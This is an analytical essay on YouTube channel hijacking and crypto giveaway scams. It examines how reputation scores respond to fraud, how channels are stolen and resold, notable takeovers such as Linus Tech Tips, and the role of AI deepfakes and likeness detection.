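A designer can make this attack harder. The system that Jøsang and Ismail propose can give feedback more weight when the transaction is worth more, so a hundred honest sales of postcards would not earn a seller much trust for the sale of a painting. It can also give less weight to feedback from raters with poor reputations, much as Tweepcred did for followers with low scores, and it gives no weight to feedback from raters with no record.

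A takeover gets around both defenses because the earlier good behavior was sincere and the hijacker did none of the work. Real viewers watched Champs Network's game trailers, and many of them presumably had long records of their own, so their praise would pass any test of whether it was genuine. An on-off attacker must spend months behaving well, and raising the score needed for trust adds to those months. For a hijacker, the higher requirement only changes which channels are worth stealing.

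Discounting feedback from raters without a record would still help against the bots in a scam stream's audience. It would also silence honest people who opened an account to report the fraud.

If the owner of Champs Network did cooperate with the scammers, the broadcast was an on-off attack, although probably an unplanned one. No platform could distinguish cooperation from hijacking by the score, because both leave the same record of good videos followed by a fraud.

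### A score that remembers everything

Jøsang and Ismail designed the beta reputation system for online trade, but its formula is a convenient way to see how much fraud a good record can absorb. Let r be the number of good events in an account's past and s the number of bad ones. The score is

E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It assumes that an account has a fixed but unknown probability of behaving well each time, and that before any evidence, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each event shifts the estimate, and the remaining uncertainty has the shape of a beta distribution, which gives the system its name. E is the average of that distribution and the best guess at the probability that the next event will be good. A new account scores 1/2, and an account with seven good events and one bad one scores 8/10. Feedback can be partly good and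 partly bad, in which case r and s are fractions.

For a channel, an event could be one video or livestream that the platform eventually judges honest or fraudulent. With 500 honest videos, a channel scores 501/502, or 0.998. If a hijacker then broadcasts 20 frauds and the platform recognizes all of them, the score falls only to 501/522, or 0.960, the same as an account with 23 honest videos and no fraud. The platform would have to recognize 500 frauds to bring the score down to 0.5, a new account's starting score.

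The score responds slowly because its formula assumes one fixed probability of good behavior, so it treats 20 frauds after 500 honest videos as an unlucky run from an account that cheats about 4% of the time. The formula also ignores the order of events. It treats 20 frauds in the last day exactly like 20 frauds scattered over ten years, while a person looking at the list would conclude that something had happened to the channel.

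### A score that forgets

Jøsang and Ismail deal with changes in behavior by adding a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Each time a new event arrives, the system multiplies the old totals r and s by this factor before adding the new event. With a factor of 0.9, the latest event counts in full, the one before it counts as 0.9 and the one before that as 0.81. The weights of an endless run of good events add up to 10, so a channel that has behaved well for a long time settles at 11/12, or 0.917. After k frauds, the score is

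E = (10 × 0.9^k + 1) / 12

| Frauds recognized | 500 honest videos, nothing forgotten | Long honest record, factor 0.9 | New account, nothing forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.630 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.482 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.960 | 0.185 | 0.045 |

With forgetting, the score falls below 0.5 after seven frauds instead of more than 500. The faster response hurts honest channels, because a long record raises their score little more than a short one. A channel with 20 honest videos scores 0.907 and one with 500 scores 0.917, compared with 0.955 and 0.998 without forgetting. Mistakes also do more damage to an honest channel's score. One wrongly recorded fraud lowers it from 0.917 to 0.833, and the channel needs 24 more honest videos to get back to 0.91.

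Quick forgetting also helps an attacker who plans to cheat more than once. After 20 frauds, the channel in the table needs only 18 good videos to return to a score of 0.8. Without forgetting, a new account that began with 20 frauds would need 83 good videos to reach that score.

A milder factor of 0.99 lets a long-standing honest channel reach a score of 0.990, but a hijacker can then commit 68 recognized frauds before the score drops below 0.5. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, criticize the literature for offering no basis for choosing the factor. They also show that forgetting limits how certain a score can be. For a factor of 0.9, they say the limit is the certainty that about eight ordinary observations would give, although their formula gives ten.

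A discounted reputation score gives old behavior less weight than recent behavior. In a model where an account moves between hidden states, each with its own probability of good behavior, a score that weights all past behavior equally predicts better than any discounted score if accounts rarely change state. Few channels are ever hijacked, so a platform that chose its discount factor to make the best predictions across all channels would discount old behavior slowly. A thief who hijacked a channel could then exploit its good record for longer. The platform would prefer faster discounting only if it treated missing a fraud as much worse than an ordinary error.

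The hidden-state model also suggests a better way to respond. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a thief takes over a channel between one video and the next, and that the platform records 95% of a thief's videos as fraud and, by mistake, 1% of an honest owner's. After a long run of good videos, one recorded fraud raises the probability of a takeover to about 9%, because a mistake is still the likelier explanation. A second in a row raises it to about 91%, and a third to more than 99%. These inputs are invented, but the calculation responds much faster than the beta score and does not ruin an honest channel over one error. It allows for the possibility of a takeover, which neither version of the beta score does. Jøsang and Ismail assume that the system has authenticated every participant and that nobody can change identity.

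The forgetting factor has another weakness on a video platform because it discounts old events only when a new one arrives. A channel that uploads nothing for five years keeps its score of 0.917. A score that decayed with calendar time would slowly return an idle channel to a newcomer's score and make it less attractive to thieves, but it would also disadvantage creators who take long breaks.

### Waiting for the first report

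All of these scores change only after somebody recognizes and records a fraud. Until then, a newly hijacked channel has the same record it had under its owner, so any formula that uses only the record must give it the same score. Changing the forgetting factor doesn't help, and neither does the hidden-state calculation, which also needs a recorded fraud before its result changes. A hijacked channel with 500 honest videos therefore has a beta score of 0.998 when the stream begins and the same score when the first victim pays.

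In the Champs Network case, the traced payments arrived within about two hours, but the stream was still running more than seven hours after a fan raised the alarm. Even if YouTube had recorded each broadcast as a fraud at once, the channel might still have scored higher than a new account. A stream that restarts every two hours produces about four broadcasts in seven hours. Under the beta score with a factor of 0.9, four frauds would have left the channel at 0.630, compared with 0.5 for a new account.

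A platform could count each user report, rather than each broadcast, as an event. Seven reports would then push the score below 0.5, perhaps within minutes. But seven people with a grudge could do the same to an honest channel, so the platform would probably want to check the reports first, which takes time.

Bad feedback also tends to be scarce. Resnick and colleagues found that people on eBay often left no feedback, usually tried to negotiate before complaining, and sometimes kept quiet for fear of retaliation. Viewers of a scam stream don't have to fear a bad rating in return, but reporting it still takes effort and brings them nothing. People who recognize the fraud can leave without reporting it, while those who believe it are waiting for their money to double and may not realize what has happened until the stream is over.

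Good feedback arrives much faster than bad feedback, since a platform can measure clicks and viewing time within seconds. If these count as good events, bots could raise the channel's score during the fraud.

By the time the reports arrive, the hijacker may be gone and the owner back in control. A score that quickly discounts older behavior then does the most harm to the owner. If the platform recorded 20 frauds during the takeover and didn't remove the hijacker's broadcasts from the record, the owner would get the channel back with a score of 0.185, well below that of a new account.

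## How channels are stolen, sold and rented

In Tadelis's model, a new owner gets a good name by buying it. A YouTube channel can also pass to a thief, to someone who rents it for an evening, or to whoever gets into an account that its owner has stopped using. Sometimes the owner stays and only the channel's subject changes. The second premise of the ranking argument is that a channel's advantages stay with the account through all these changes. Its subscribers do stay, but it is harder to tell from the known cases whether the recommender system still treats the account as it did before.

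### How a takeover works

Many takeovers begin with an email. Creators often publish an address for business offers, and thieves write to it posing as advertisers. Google, which had been disrupting such campaigns since late 2019, reported in 2021 that the thieves usually asked the creator to demonstrate an antivirus program, a music player or an online game. Once the creator agreed, the thieves sent a link to malware disguised as the software.

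The malware copied the session cookies from the creator's browser. A website sets a session cookie after a login so that the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. The site treats anyone who loads the copied cookie into another browser as already logged in, so they don't need the password or the second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. The malware ran once and left nothing behind, so security programs had little to find afterwards.

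Google called cookie theft decades old and suggested that it had returned because more people were using two-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password less useful. The earlier trade in passwords fits that explanation. Rapid7's *Leaked YouTube Credentials Growing in Popularity on Dark Web Forums* (2020) noted that none of the sellers at the time mentioned two-factor authentication, perhaps because the victims had never turned it on. YouTube made it compulsory from November 2021 for creators who earn money on the platform, but it doesn't protect them if someone steals a cookie.

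Other thieves use a fake login page. In April 2026, Malwarebytes' *Fake YouTube copyright notices can steal your Google login* described one that showed creators a copyright complaint with their own profile picture, subscriber count and latest video. Several groups of attackers shared the system, which Malwarebytes compared to a franchise.

*Fake Amazon Music x YouTube deal lures creators into a Google login trap* (Dasic, 2026), also from Malwarebytes, covers a newer version. On August 27, 2026, YouTube announced that Amazon had joined its shopping program, which pays creators a commission on products they tag. Weeks later, a wave of websites offered creators a fake, invitation-only advertising deal with Amazon Music. The sites were available in nine languages and had a working calculator that estimated the payout. They showed creators their own channel statistics, asked them to "verify"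 the channel by logging in to Google, and stole the login details.

Fake login pages work partly because a channel's statistics are public. Thieves can use them both to choose which channels to steal and to make the bait look genuine. Google now recommends passkeys, which should defeat these pages because they work only on the real site. Passkeys do not help once malware has copied a cookie, so Google also tells owners to scan for malware.

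Criminals have also used deepfakes and stolen channels to steal other channels. Bitdefender's *YouTube Warns Creators of Targeted AI-Powered Phishing Scam to Take Over Accounts* describes an AI-generated video in which YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, appeared to announce new payment terms. The thieves shared the video privately with creators and sent them to a fake login page. In July 2025, Lon.TV's *The Most Elaborate YouTube Credential Stealing Phishing Attack I've Ever Seen* described an approach from a channel that posed as Sony and had probably belonged to someone else.

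Thieves rebrand a stolen channel within minutes. Bitdefender's *Stream-Jacking 2.0* (January 2024) describes some takeovers that the company's researchers watched as they happened. In one, the scam was already streaming and the channel had a new name, handle and picture, but its old videos were still visible. A couple of minutes later, the videos were private and the banner had changed. After another couple of minutes, nothing of the original channel remained. The researchers think software does most of this work. YouTube allows two name and handle changes every 14 days, and because few creators ever make one, the thief usually has both available.

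If the broadcast starts before the hijacker finishes rebranding the channel, an automatic defense that waits for a new name, a new banner and hidden videos will act after the scam has begun. To act sooner, it would have to respond to the login or to the first change.

### What a stolen channel costs

The person who steals a channel often isn't the one who broadcasts from it. Google traced the campaigns it studied to hackers recruited on a Russian-language forum, who either sold each channel to the highest bidder or used it for cryptocurrency scams. It found about 15,000 accounts the attackers used to contact creators and at least 1,011 web domains they registered to deliver malware. Google restored about 4,000 stolen accounts. Its filters cut the attackers' email on Gmail by 99.6% within months, but the attackers moved to other email providers and to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

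On the markets Google looked at, a hijacked channel cost between $3 and $4,000, depending on its number of subscribers. Buyers evidently expected the subscribers to be worth something after the sale, which supports the second premise for subscriptions but is weak evidence about ranking. A channel with more subscribers would cost more even if YouTube's recommender system discarded all its data on the channel on the day of the sale, because the new operator could still reach those subscribers through notifications. A better test would compare the prices of two channels with equal subscriber counts, one active and one idle. If buyers paid much more for the active one, they would be paying for its recent viewers, the people the homepage favors when recommending a channel's videos.

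The prices were low compared with what a successful scam can earn. DFRLab traced about $50,000 to the Champs Network stream, more than twelve times the highest price on Google's list. Most scams earn much less. Bitdefender examined a sample of the cryptocurrency wallets that hijacked channels had promoted. Most had received nothing, although many were new. The rest had received $528,200 to $600,500 in total, depending on the exchange rate, and some of that may have been the criminals moving their own money.

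Besides running giveaway scams, some thieves demand a ransom from the channel's owner, and others post videos that offer free copies of paid software and link to malware. *Dissecting YouTube's Malware Distribution Network* (Terefos, 2025) identified more than 3,000 such videos in a network that had been active since at least 2021 and often used compromised accounts. According to *From Cracks to Crooks* (2025), a study of the same trade, older, verified or monetized accounts also help attackers get past some of YouTube's checks. If so, an old account could be useful to a thief even with no remaining viewers.

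Malware distributors also have less reason to rebrand a hijacked channel. Silent Push, a security company, investigated the takeover of Los Displicentes, an Argentine football channel with 2.1 million subscribers. The thieves added a video advertising a cracked version of Adobe's editing software and left the channel's genuine uploads in place. A system that looks for sudden name changes would not have detected the takeover.

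### The best-known takeovers

On March 23, 2023, thieves took over Linus Tech Tips, a Canadian channel that reviews computer hardware. It had 15.3 million subscribers, according to a Verge report quoted in GigaLaw's *Hackers Post Videos About Crypto Scams on Linus Tech Tips YouTube Channel*. Dexerto's *Linus Tech Tips explains how YouTube channel got hacked* reported that the owner, Linus Sebastian, said a team member had downloaded what looked like a sponsorship offer. He confirmed that the thieves had stolen a login session, according to Neowin's *Linus Tech Tips YouTube channels were hacked due to a session hijacking attack*.

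The security firm Netcraft followed the attack as it happened and described it in *LinusTechTips YouTube channels hacked to promote cryptoscams*. Its staff noticed the attack at about 10:30 GMT, or 3:30 a.m. in Vancouver, where Sebastian's company has its offices. The thieves had renamed the channel and were looping a real discussion about cryptocurrency between Musk, the investor Cathie Wood and Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey. A QR code led to a fake Tesla giveaway. When the internet company Cloudflare put a phishing warning on the giveaway website, the thieves registered two new ones, changed the links and kept the scam running. In their hurry, they broke the payment links on one of the new sites.

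*Linus Tech Tips YouTube Channel Hacked to Promote Crypto Scams* (Tyson, 2023) reports that Sebastian's team regained control and then lost it again. YouTube terminated the main channel about an hour after Netcraft noticed the attack, and two sister channels two hours after that. YouTube said the channel had violated its Community Guidelines, which blamed the channel for what the hijackers did. Sebastian later regained his channels.

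Digital Trends' *Linus Tech Tips offline after cryptoscam* reported that the main channel kept its verification badge during the takeover. Champs Network also kept its badge when it was hijacked a year later. The Linus Tech Tips thieves took in just over $14,000. Champs Network had about one thirty-sixth as many subscribers, but its stream brought in more than three times as much. The two scams differed in length and footage, and neither total is complete, but the comparison does not support the idea that takings rise with a stolen channel's subscriber count.

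Being large did not protect owners much either. In June 2024, the YouTube channel of 7News, the news service of an Australian television network, showed a deepfake of Musk after it was hijacked. Rao mentions a cryptocurrency scam on an official Google channel. The largest sum on record comes from May 2021, before deepfakes were common in these scams. Tenable's *Fake Bitcoin, Ethereum, Dogecoin, Cardano, Ripple and Shiba Inu Giveaways Proliferate on YouTube Live* reports that criminals collected more than $9 million through fake *Saturday Night Live* streams on hijacked accounts during the weekend when Musk hosted the program. Most of the demand probably came from the event itself, since a large audience was already searching for Musk and Dogecoin.

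On other platforms, the thief may want to keep the account's old name. On January 9, 2024, an intruder used the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to announce that it had approved funds that hold bitcoin, a day before it actually did. The SEC said later that month that the intruder had gained control of the phone number linked to the account and used it to reset the password. This is a SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move somebody's number to another device. Two-factor authentication had been off since July 2023, when SEC staff asked X to disable it because they were having trouble logging in. Prosecutors said that the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction.

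The false SEC post is a case of account takeover, but it is poor evidence about the effect of ranking. Reporters and traders watch that account, so the post would probably have spread even if X had shown every post in chronological order.

### What Bitdefender counted

The largest published counts come from Bitdefender, which also sells a channel protection service to creators. Its *A Deep Dive into Stream-Jacking Attacks on YouTube* reports 1,370 livestreams on 1,190 hijacked channels in data collected from July 27 to September 28, 2023. That is almost 19 channels a day, with barely more than one stream each. Most of these channels apparently hosted only one scam before YouTube removed them, their owners recovered them or the thieves moved on. Some recordings stayed up for weeks, while YouTube removed others within seconds.

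*Account Takeover Attacks on Social Media* (Bîzgă, 2025) reports that Bitdefender found more than 9,000 malicious livestreams in 2024. This is a modest increase from the rate of about 7,800 a year found in the 2023 study, and some of it may be due to improvements in the company's methods.

| | July to September 2023 | January 2024 report | During 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers, largest channel | 9.99 million | 12.5 million | 28.1 million |
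| Lifetime views, most-viewed channel | 3.6 billion | 3.9 billion | 12.4 billion |
| Subscribers, median channel | 2,260 | 3,955 | not given |

Bitdefender described the growth between the first two columns as alarming, but part of it comes from the way the company counted. The later data seem to include the earlier, since five of the ten largest channels in the January 2024 report appear in the 2023 report with identical subscriber counts. The median rose by 75%, which is better evidence that the thieves were getting into bigger channels, because the median can fall as data accumulate, whereas the size of the largest channel cannot.

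The lifetime views don't measure how many people a scam reached. They come from the owner's old videos, and a fan who watched a hundred of those videos counts a hundred times. Bîzgă nevertheless suggests that if criminals converted just 1% of 12.4 billion views, 124 million potential victims would be exposed.

The 2023 study bears on the second premise because it found that some streams began with a large artificial audience, and that many of these were left with one or two viewers when the operators stopped paying for it. Neither subscribers nor the recommender system was bringing those channels much of an audience. Some of the subscribers may also have been fake. Bitdefender found many channels with few subscribers, and it took a median as high as 2,260 as a possible sign that operators had inflated the numbers. But a genuine channel with 2,000 subscribers would attract just as few viewers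 if most of those subscribers had stopped watching years ago, so the benefit may stay with the account and still be almost nothing.

These figures also rest on an inference about how the operators got the channels. The researchers searched for channels with similar names, titles and thumbnails. Most of those they found had no videos except the scam, and the researchers assumed that hijackers had hidden or deleted the originals. Leftover playlists and community posts sometimes confirmed that a channel had belonged to somebody else. View counts sometimes did too, because the median channel in the study had 211,820 lifetime views, and a channel opened a week earlier for a scam would be unlikely to have that many. None of this evidence shows whether the owner had agreed to let someone else use the channel.

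### When the owner agrees

An owner who sells an account gives it up for good, while one who rents it out expects it back. An abandoned account is one its owner no longer checks, and it may later be stolen, sold or reopened by the same owner. An owner can also change a channel's subject, for example from gaming to cryptocurrency.

The categories overlap. A thief may sell a channel to a buyer who believes the seller owns it. A scammer who rents a channel may change the password and keep it. Rented and stolen channels can both run the same fake Tesla event, so an outsider usually has to guess whether a channel was rented or stolen.

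YouTube has more evidence than an outsider, though not always enough. In a rental like the one DFRLab suspected in the Champs Network case, the owner might hand over the password. YouTube would then receive a login from an unfamiliar device, perhaps in another country, just as it would after a theft. Google's *Safety tips and resources for YouTube creators* describes an authorized alternative, in which the owner gives another person a role on the channel without sharing the password. This leaves a record of the invitation, so anyone who planned to blame hackers later would have reason to avoid it. The owner could also stream the scammer's video from their usual computer at home. The login would then look normal, and the only signs of a problem would be the new name, the hidden videos and the stream itself.

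The owner's response is also some evidence of whether a channel was stolen or was sold or rented. The owner of Leo-Kun appealed to YouTube in public while the scam was running, whereas the owner of Champs Network dismissed a warning. But silence doesn't show that an owner was complicit, because a victim may be asleep. Linus Tech Tips, for example, lost its channels in the middle of the night.

A second hard case is the purchase of an old account. Suppose someone buys a ten-year-old account with 300 subscribers and uses it to post videos about a trading bot that steals its users' deposits. The buyer logs in from a new place and changes the recovery email address, as a thief would. The seller has been paid and doesn't complain, so a recovery process that relies on the owner's complaint would never start. The buyer gets few viewers from the account and pays mainly for its age, which may help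 the videos pass YouTube's checks and reassure people who look at the profile.

An honest buyer who takes over a cooking channel and keeps publishing recipes also logs in from a new place and changes the recovery address. YouTube could ask for proof of identity at that point, but it could not tell from the login which buyers were planning fraud.

Suppose a sports club's Facebook page begins to post about an investment scheme after five years of silence. The person posting may have guessed a former volunteer's password, may have bought the page from the volunteer, or may be the volunteer. The long gap makes the account look unusual, but it also makes it hard for Facebook to tell whether the operator is new. Comparing the current device and location with those from five years ago is nearly useless, because people replace their phones and move house in that time. Many of the followers will have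 stopped using Facebook or forgotten the club, so the follower count may overstate the page's audience.

When owners change a channel's direction themselves, the login is normal and the change is often gradual, though it can be abrupt. A creator can legitimately rename a gaming channel, hide the old videos and start a weekly program about cryptocurrency, even though these are most of the changes hijackers make.

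### What ranking needs to know

A channel's record can help predict whether its usual viewers will be interested in the next video, as long as the subject and style stay roughly the same. It can also help predict whether that video will be honest, if the same person is still in charge. The cases above differ in which of these predictions fail.

| What happened | Is the old record still a guide to viewers' interest? | Is it still a guide to honesty? |
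|---|---|---|
| Theft, then a new name and subject | Hardly | No |
| Theft, with the old videos left in place | Yes, for the owner's videos | No |
| Rental for a scam | Hardly | No, and less so afterwards |
| Sale to someone who continues the channel | Mostly | Unknown |
| Idle account under a new operator | Weakly | No |
| Same owner, new subject | Weakly | Mostly |

The table omits whether the owner consented, because this does not help with either prediction when the platform chooses an audience for a new stream. A fake Tesla event should get no more credit from a gaming channel's reputation if the channel was rented than if it was stolen. For this purpose, the platform needs to know whether the operator or the content has changed.

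The two predictions also call for different responses. If a creator moves from games to cooking, YouTube could stop assuming that the gaming fans will be interested and change nothing else. Its ranking may do this already as those fans ignore the new videos. If the operator has changed, YouTube can't rely on viewers losing interest, because a convincing fraud may hold their attention. It would have to withhold trust until the new operator had earned it, which would also slow down the honest buyer of the cooking channel.

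The available evidence supports the second premise for subscriptions, which pass to the new operator in full, and for the badge in two cases, Linus Tech Tips and Champs Network. Whether a channel's advantage in recommendations also passes to the new operator has not been directly measured, because nobody outside the platforms has compared the recommendations a channel received just before a takeover with those it received just after. YouTube could make that comparison from its own logs for every channel it has restored.

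Once the fraud is over, how YouTube should treat a channel's owner depends on whether they consented. A victim of theft should get the channel back with the hijacker's broadcasts struck from its record, while an owner who rented the channel out might do it again. YouTube therefore has to decide whose record to clear, often without knowing whether the channel was stolen or rented. If it believes everyone who reports a hijacking, owners can rent out their channels with almost no consequences. Refusing to believe them would be worse for creators like Sebastian, who lost three channels because a colleague opened a file.

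## What AI-generated video adds to the fraud

A stolen channel's record can give a stream a good start, but the stream then has to keep its viewers. The fourth premise of the ranking argument is that AI-generated fraud keeps viewers well enough to avoid demotion. Giveaway scams are older than deepfakes, so it is useful to compare the AI-generated streams with the earlier kind.

### The scam with genuine footage

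*Cryptocurrency Giveaway Scam with YouTube Live Stream* (Vakilinia, 2022) gives the clearest picture of the older version of the scam. On May 15 and 16, 2022, Vakilinia searched YouTube for words such as "bitcoin", "giveaway" and "musk" and found 18 scam streams, all of which looped real interviews. Thirteen used a July 2021 conversation between Musk, Jack Dorsey and Cathie Wood, apparently the same footage that the Linus Tech Tips thieves used in 2023. Two used a 2020 podcast episode with Musk, and three used an interview with Michael Saylor of MicroStrategy, a software company known for buying bitcoin.

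The offer to double viewers' money appeared in text around the picture and was not made by anyone in these videos. The text also sent viewers to a website that displayed live cryptocurrency prices, invented transactions and warnings that the fund was running out. Some sites had a support chat. Vakilinia asked one a range of questions and concluded that a person was answering.

Every account was created before 2015 and had a new name, such as "Tesla Official" or "MicroStrategy". The streams had between 900 and 46,000 viewers when he checked. One had 104,000 likes, almost four times as many as the original podcast episode, and he suspected that the scammers had bought some of the likes.

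The deposits Vakilinia listed in the scammers' wallets total about 14 bitcoin and 179 ether, or roughly $780,000 at that week's prices. One site using MicroStrategy's name took about a third of the money, and another site took nothing. Some of the deposits may have been the scammers' own money, a problem Bitdefender also had with its wallet figures. Vakilinia also cites the security firm Group-IB, which counted 36 fake giveaway streams over three days in February 2022 and estimated that they had brought in more than $1.6 million.

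The scammers did not need AI to find an audience or collect money. Vakilinia expected them to use deepfakes next, with a fake celebrity asking viewers for the money directly.

### What a synthetic speaker changes

AI-generated video lets scammers show the celebrity making the offer. In a looped interview, Musk talks about bitcoin in general while a banner promises to double it, and a careful viewer might wonder why he never mentions the giveaway. In the Champs Network stream, a synthetic Musk read out the terms.

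Scripted speech also makes it easier to exploit the day's news. The deepfake stream that Coinbase reported in November 2026 coincided with a Tesla event. According to Colliander (2026), in *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna*, the company presented its "flying" Roadster in McGregor, Texas, on October 15, and the scammers started a YouTube stream designed to look like Tesla's own broadcast. IBTimes UK's *Fake Trump Bitcoin Giveaway Streams Are Everywhere* (2026) describes a fake Donald Trump who promised during the Super Bowl to double people's funds, reportedly to about 200,000 viewers.

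It's hard to credit AI with the success of scams tied to live events, because the fake *Saturday Night Live* streams of 2021 used the same tactic before deepfakes were common.

Language may matter more. Musk gives his interviews in English, so viewers who didn't understand English could follow little of the older scams beyond the banner. A generated voice can make the same pitch in Spanish or Turkish. This would help scammers most on stolen channels whose regular audience speaks another language, although nobody has measured how much.

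Coinbase told its customers that generative AI had made convincing deepfake attacks cheaper and faster to launch, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-захист Coinbase заблокував переказ $4,7 млн шахраям із дипфейком Ілона Маска* (2026). Coinbase was promoting its own AI defenses at the time, but the claim is plausible because the supply of suitable interviews with Musk is limited, while a scammer with a voice model can make twenty versions of a pitch in an afternoon and keep the one that works.

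The click-rate model from earlier gives an idea of how much that could help. Suppose the click rates of different versions follow a bell curve with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 will then average about 4.9%. With rival videos at 4%, an ordinary version on the established channel drops out after 4,000 impressions, as before. The best version never drops out, because its estimated click rate starts at 8% and settles at 4.9%. On a new channel, even the best version's estimate starts at 2%, so it never appears. In this example, the scammer needs both the established channel and the best version for the video to keep being recommended.

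These inputs are invented, and the scammer has to use up broadcasts to find out which version is best. Clicks also depend largely on the title and thumbnail, which scammers could always vary without AI.

### Does a deepfake hold viewers longer?

Nobody has published a direct comparison of watch time or payments between deepfake streams and looped real footage, but the published cases give a rough idea of the audiences and money involved.

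| Scam | Footage | Audience displayed | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 streams, May 2022 | Genuine | 900 to 46,000 each | About $780,000 in total |
| Linus Tech Tips, March 2023 | Genuine | Not given | Just over $14,000 |
| Champs Network, June 2024 | Deepfake | Up to 81,000, probably with bots | $50,537 traced |
| Fake Tesla event, October 2026 | Deepfake | More than 500,000 | About $5.2 million attempted by Coinbase customers |

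The first three rows show no clear advantage for either kind of footage. The Champs Network stream made more than the Linus Tech Tips thieves did, but less than several of the 2022 sites. The figure in the last row is much larger, but it counts what Coinbase customers tried to send, and Coinbase blocked most of it. Colliander estimates that about $465,000 got through, though Coinbase has not published a figure. Customers of other exchanges may also have paid.

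In 2022, Coinbase customers made 41 of the 151 ether payments that Vakilinia found. By October 2026, hundreds of them were trying to pay. That might be because the fake Musk was more convincing, but it might equally be because of the Roadster, a bigger audience or the growth of Coinbase.

Deepfakes could also rank lower than real footage even if they defraud viewers more effectively. A podcast episode with the real Musk gives people interested in him something to watch. Many of them could stay for half an hour without noticing the banner or caring about it, adding to the watch time without ever paying. The short Champs Network clip contained little except the offer. A deepfake might therefore persuade a larger share of its viewers to pay but still lose most of them sooner, and YouTube's ranking system cannot directly detect payments made through a cryptocurrency wallet.

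Only YouTube has the watch times that would settle this.

### AI images on Facebook

Facebook provides better evidence that ranking can carry synthetic content to strangers, although the evidence concerns still images and is almost three years old. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. A Page is a public profile for a business, group or celebrity, roughly Facebook's version of a channel.

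The researchers found the Pages by searching for repeated captions such as "Made it with my own hands", following links between Pages, checking tips from users and looking at what Facebook recommended to them. They identified AI images from visible mistakes, such as a statue with three hands, and from a style repeated across a series of posts. The median Page had 71,000 followers. One image of a kitchen got 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions, making it one of the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

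Some of the 120 Pages were spam that sent people to websites full of advertising. Others were scams that offered products that did not exist or tried to obtain personal details. Forty-six had changed their names, often after covering an unrelated subject. The stolen or repurposed Pages included ones that had belonged to a church in Georgia, a windmill seller and a horse services business. Some of the 46 may not have been stolen, because an owner can rename a Page or sell it.

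In one case a theft is fairly clear. A touring band opened a Page called "Rock the Nation USA" in 2011, and the Page had about 9,400 followers at the end of 2023. On December 29 it became "Life Nature" and started posting AI images. It gained 328,900 followers between December 31 and January 6, and its second post after the change received more than 32,000 likes. A booking agent for the band told the news site 404 Media that someone had hacked the Page.

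The band's 9,400 followers cannot account for a jump of that size. Either Facebook's ranking spread the new posts widely, or the thieves bought followers to make the Page look popular. DiResta and Goldstein suspected bought followers on some Pages, where the followers arrived before the Pages had posted enough to attract them. Neither explanation depends much on the Page's history, so the thieves might have done nearly as well with a new Page, unless an old account helped them avoid Facebook's checks.

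Meta reports that the share of Facebook feed views that went to posts from Pages and people the user did not follow rose from 8% in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. These figures cover every kind of post, so they show only that users saw a much larger share of content from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers also found that Facebook began to fill their own feeds with AI images from Pages they didn't follow. They thought this was probably because they had clicked on similar images for the study, but two colleagues said it had happened to them before they started investigating.

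This supports part of the fourth premise. People reacted to synthetic images in large numbers, many commenters seemed to think the images were real, and Facebook showed them to people who had not asked for them. But commenting on an image takes a few seconds and no money, while a scam livestream has to keep people watching as it asks them for money. The study also has no comparison group of Pages that posted real photographs, so it can't show that the images did well because they were synthetic.

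The sample was also unrepresentative. Pages that Facebook recommended were more likely to end up in it, so it is a poor guide to how often Facebook recommends such pages. DiResta and Goldstein warned that finding AI images by their mistakes would stop working as the models improved, so anyone repeating the study now would need a different method.

### When the face matches the channel

In most of the cases so far, the scam doesn't match the channel, as when a gaming channel suddenly becomes "Tesla". In September 2026, however, a scam appeared on a channel that did match. The YouTube channel of Input Output Group, which develops the Cardano cryptocurrency network, streamed a video in which the company's chief executive, Charles Hoskinson, promised to "double your wealth". The footage was suspected of being manipulated with AI.

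Vakilinia mentions Hoskinson among the people whose footage scammers used in 2021. At that time, a viewer who checked the channel could find that it had nothing to do with Cardano. On Input Output Group's own channel, the same check would have reassured them, because the company's name was right, the older videos were about the right subject, and a subscriber would expect to see Hoskinson there.

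A check for a new name or a sudden change of subject would have found little, because cryptocurrency videos and appearances by Hoskinson are both normal for that channel. The remaining clues would be in the offer and, if an outsider was responsible, in the login.

The match should also help the video rank. People who subscribe to a Cardano developer are interested in Cardano, and many of them presumably own some, so the recommender system would be right to predict that they would click on a video of Hoskinson. If scammers can ever reach a hijacked channel's entire existing audience, it should be in a case like this, where the system predicts viewers' interest correctly but doesn't detect the fraud.

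AI matters more here than it does for a fake Tesla channel. Genuine footage of Hoskinson would have matched the channel just as well, but the thieves would have had to add the offer in a banner, which would look odd on a company's official channel. With synthetic video, they can have Hoskinson appear to make the offer himself. AI also makes smaller channels more useful to thieves, because any creator who talks to a camera has already published enough material for someone to copy their face and voice. Scammers can then ask the creator's viewers for money in the creator's name, without needing a celebrity.

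### Likeness detection

YouTube's likeness detection tool compares the faces in newly uploaded videos with those of people who have enrolled, and flags videos in which AI may have created or altered an enrolled person's face. It resembles Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material. To enroll, a person submits a government ID and a short video of their face. YouTube says verification can take up to five days.

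*Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) traces how YouTube widened access to its likeness detection tool. Creators who earn money on the platform began to get it in October 2025, followed by a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026. Entertainers and their agencies gained access in April, and all creators aged 18 or over in May, although YouTube still calls the tool experimental and does not offer it in every country. In September, YouTube added voice matching to detect faces more accurately, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026).

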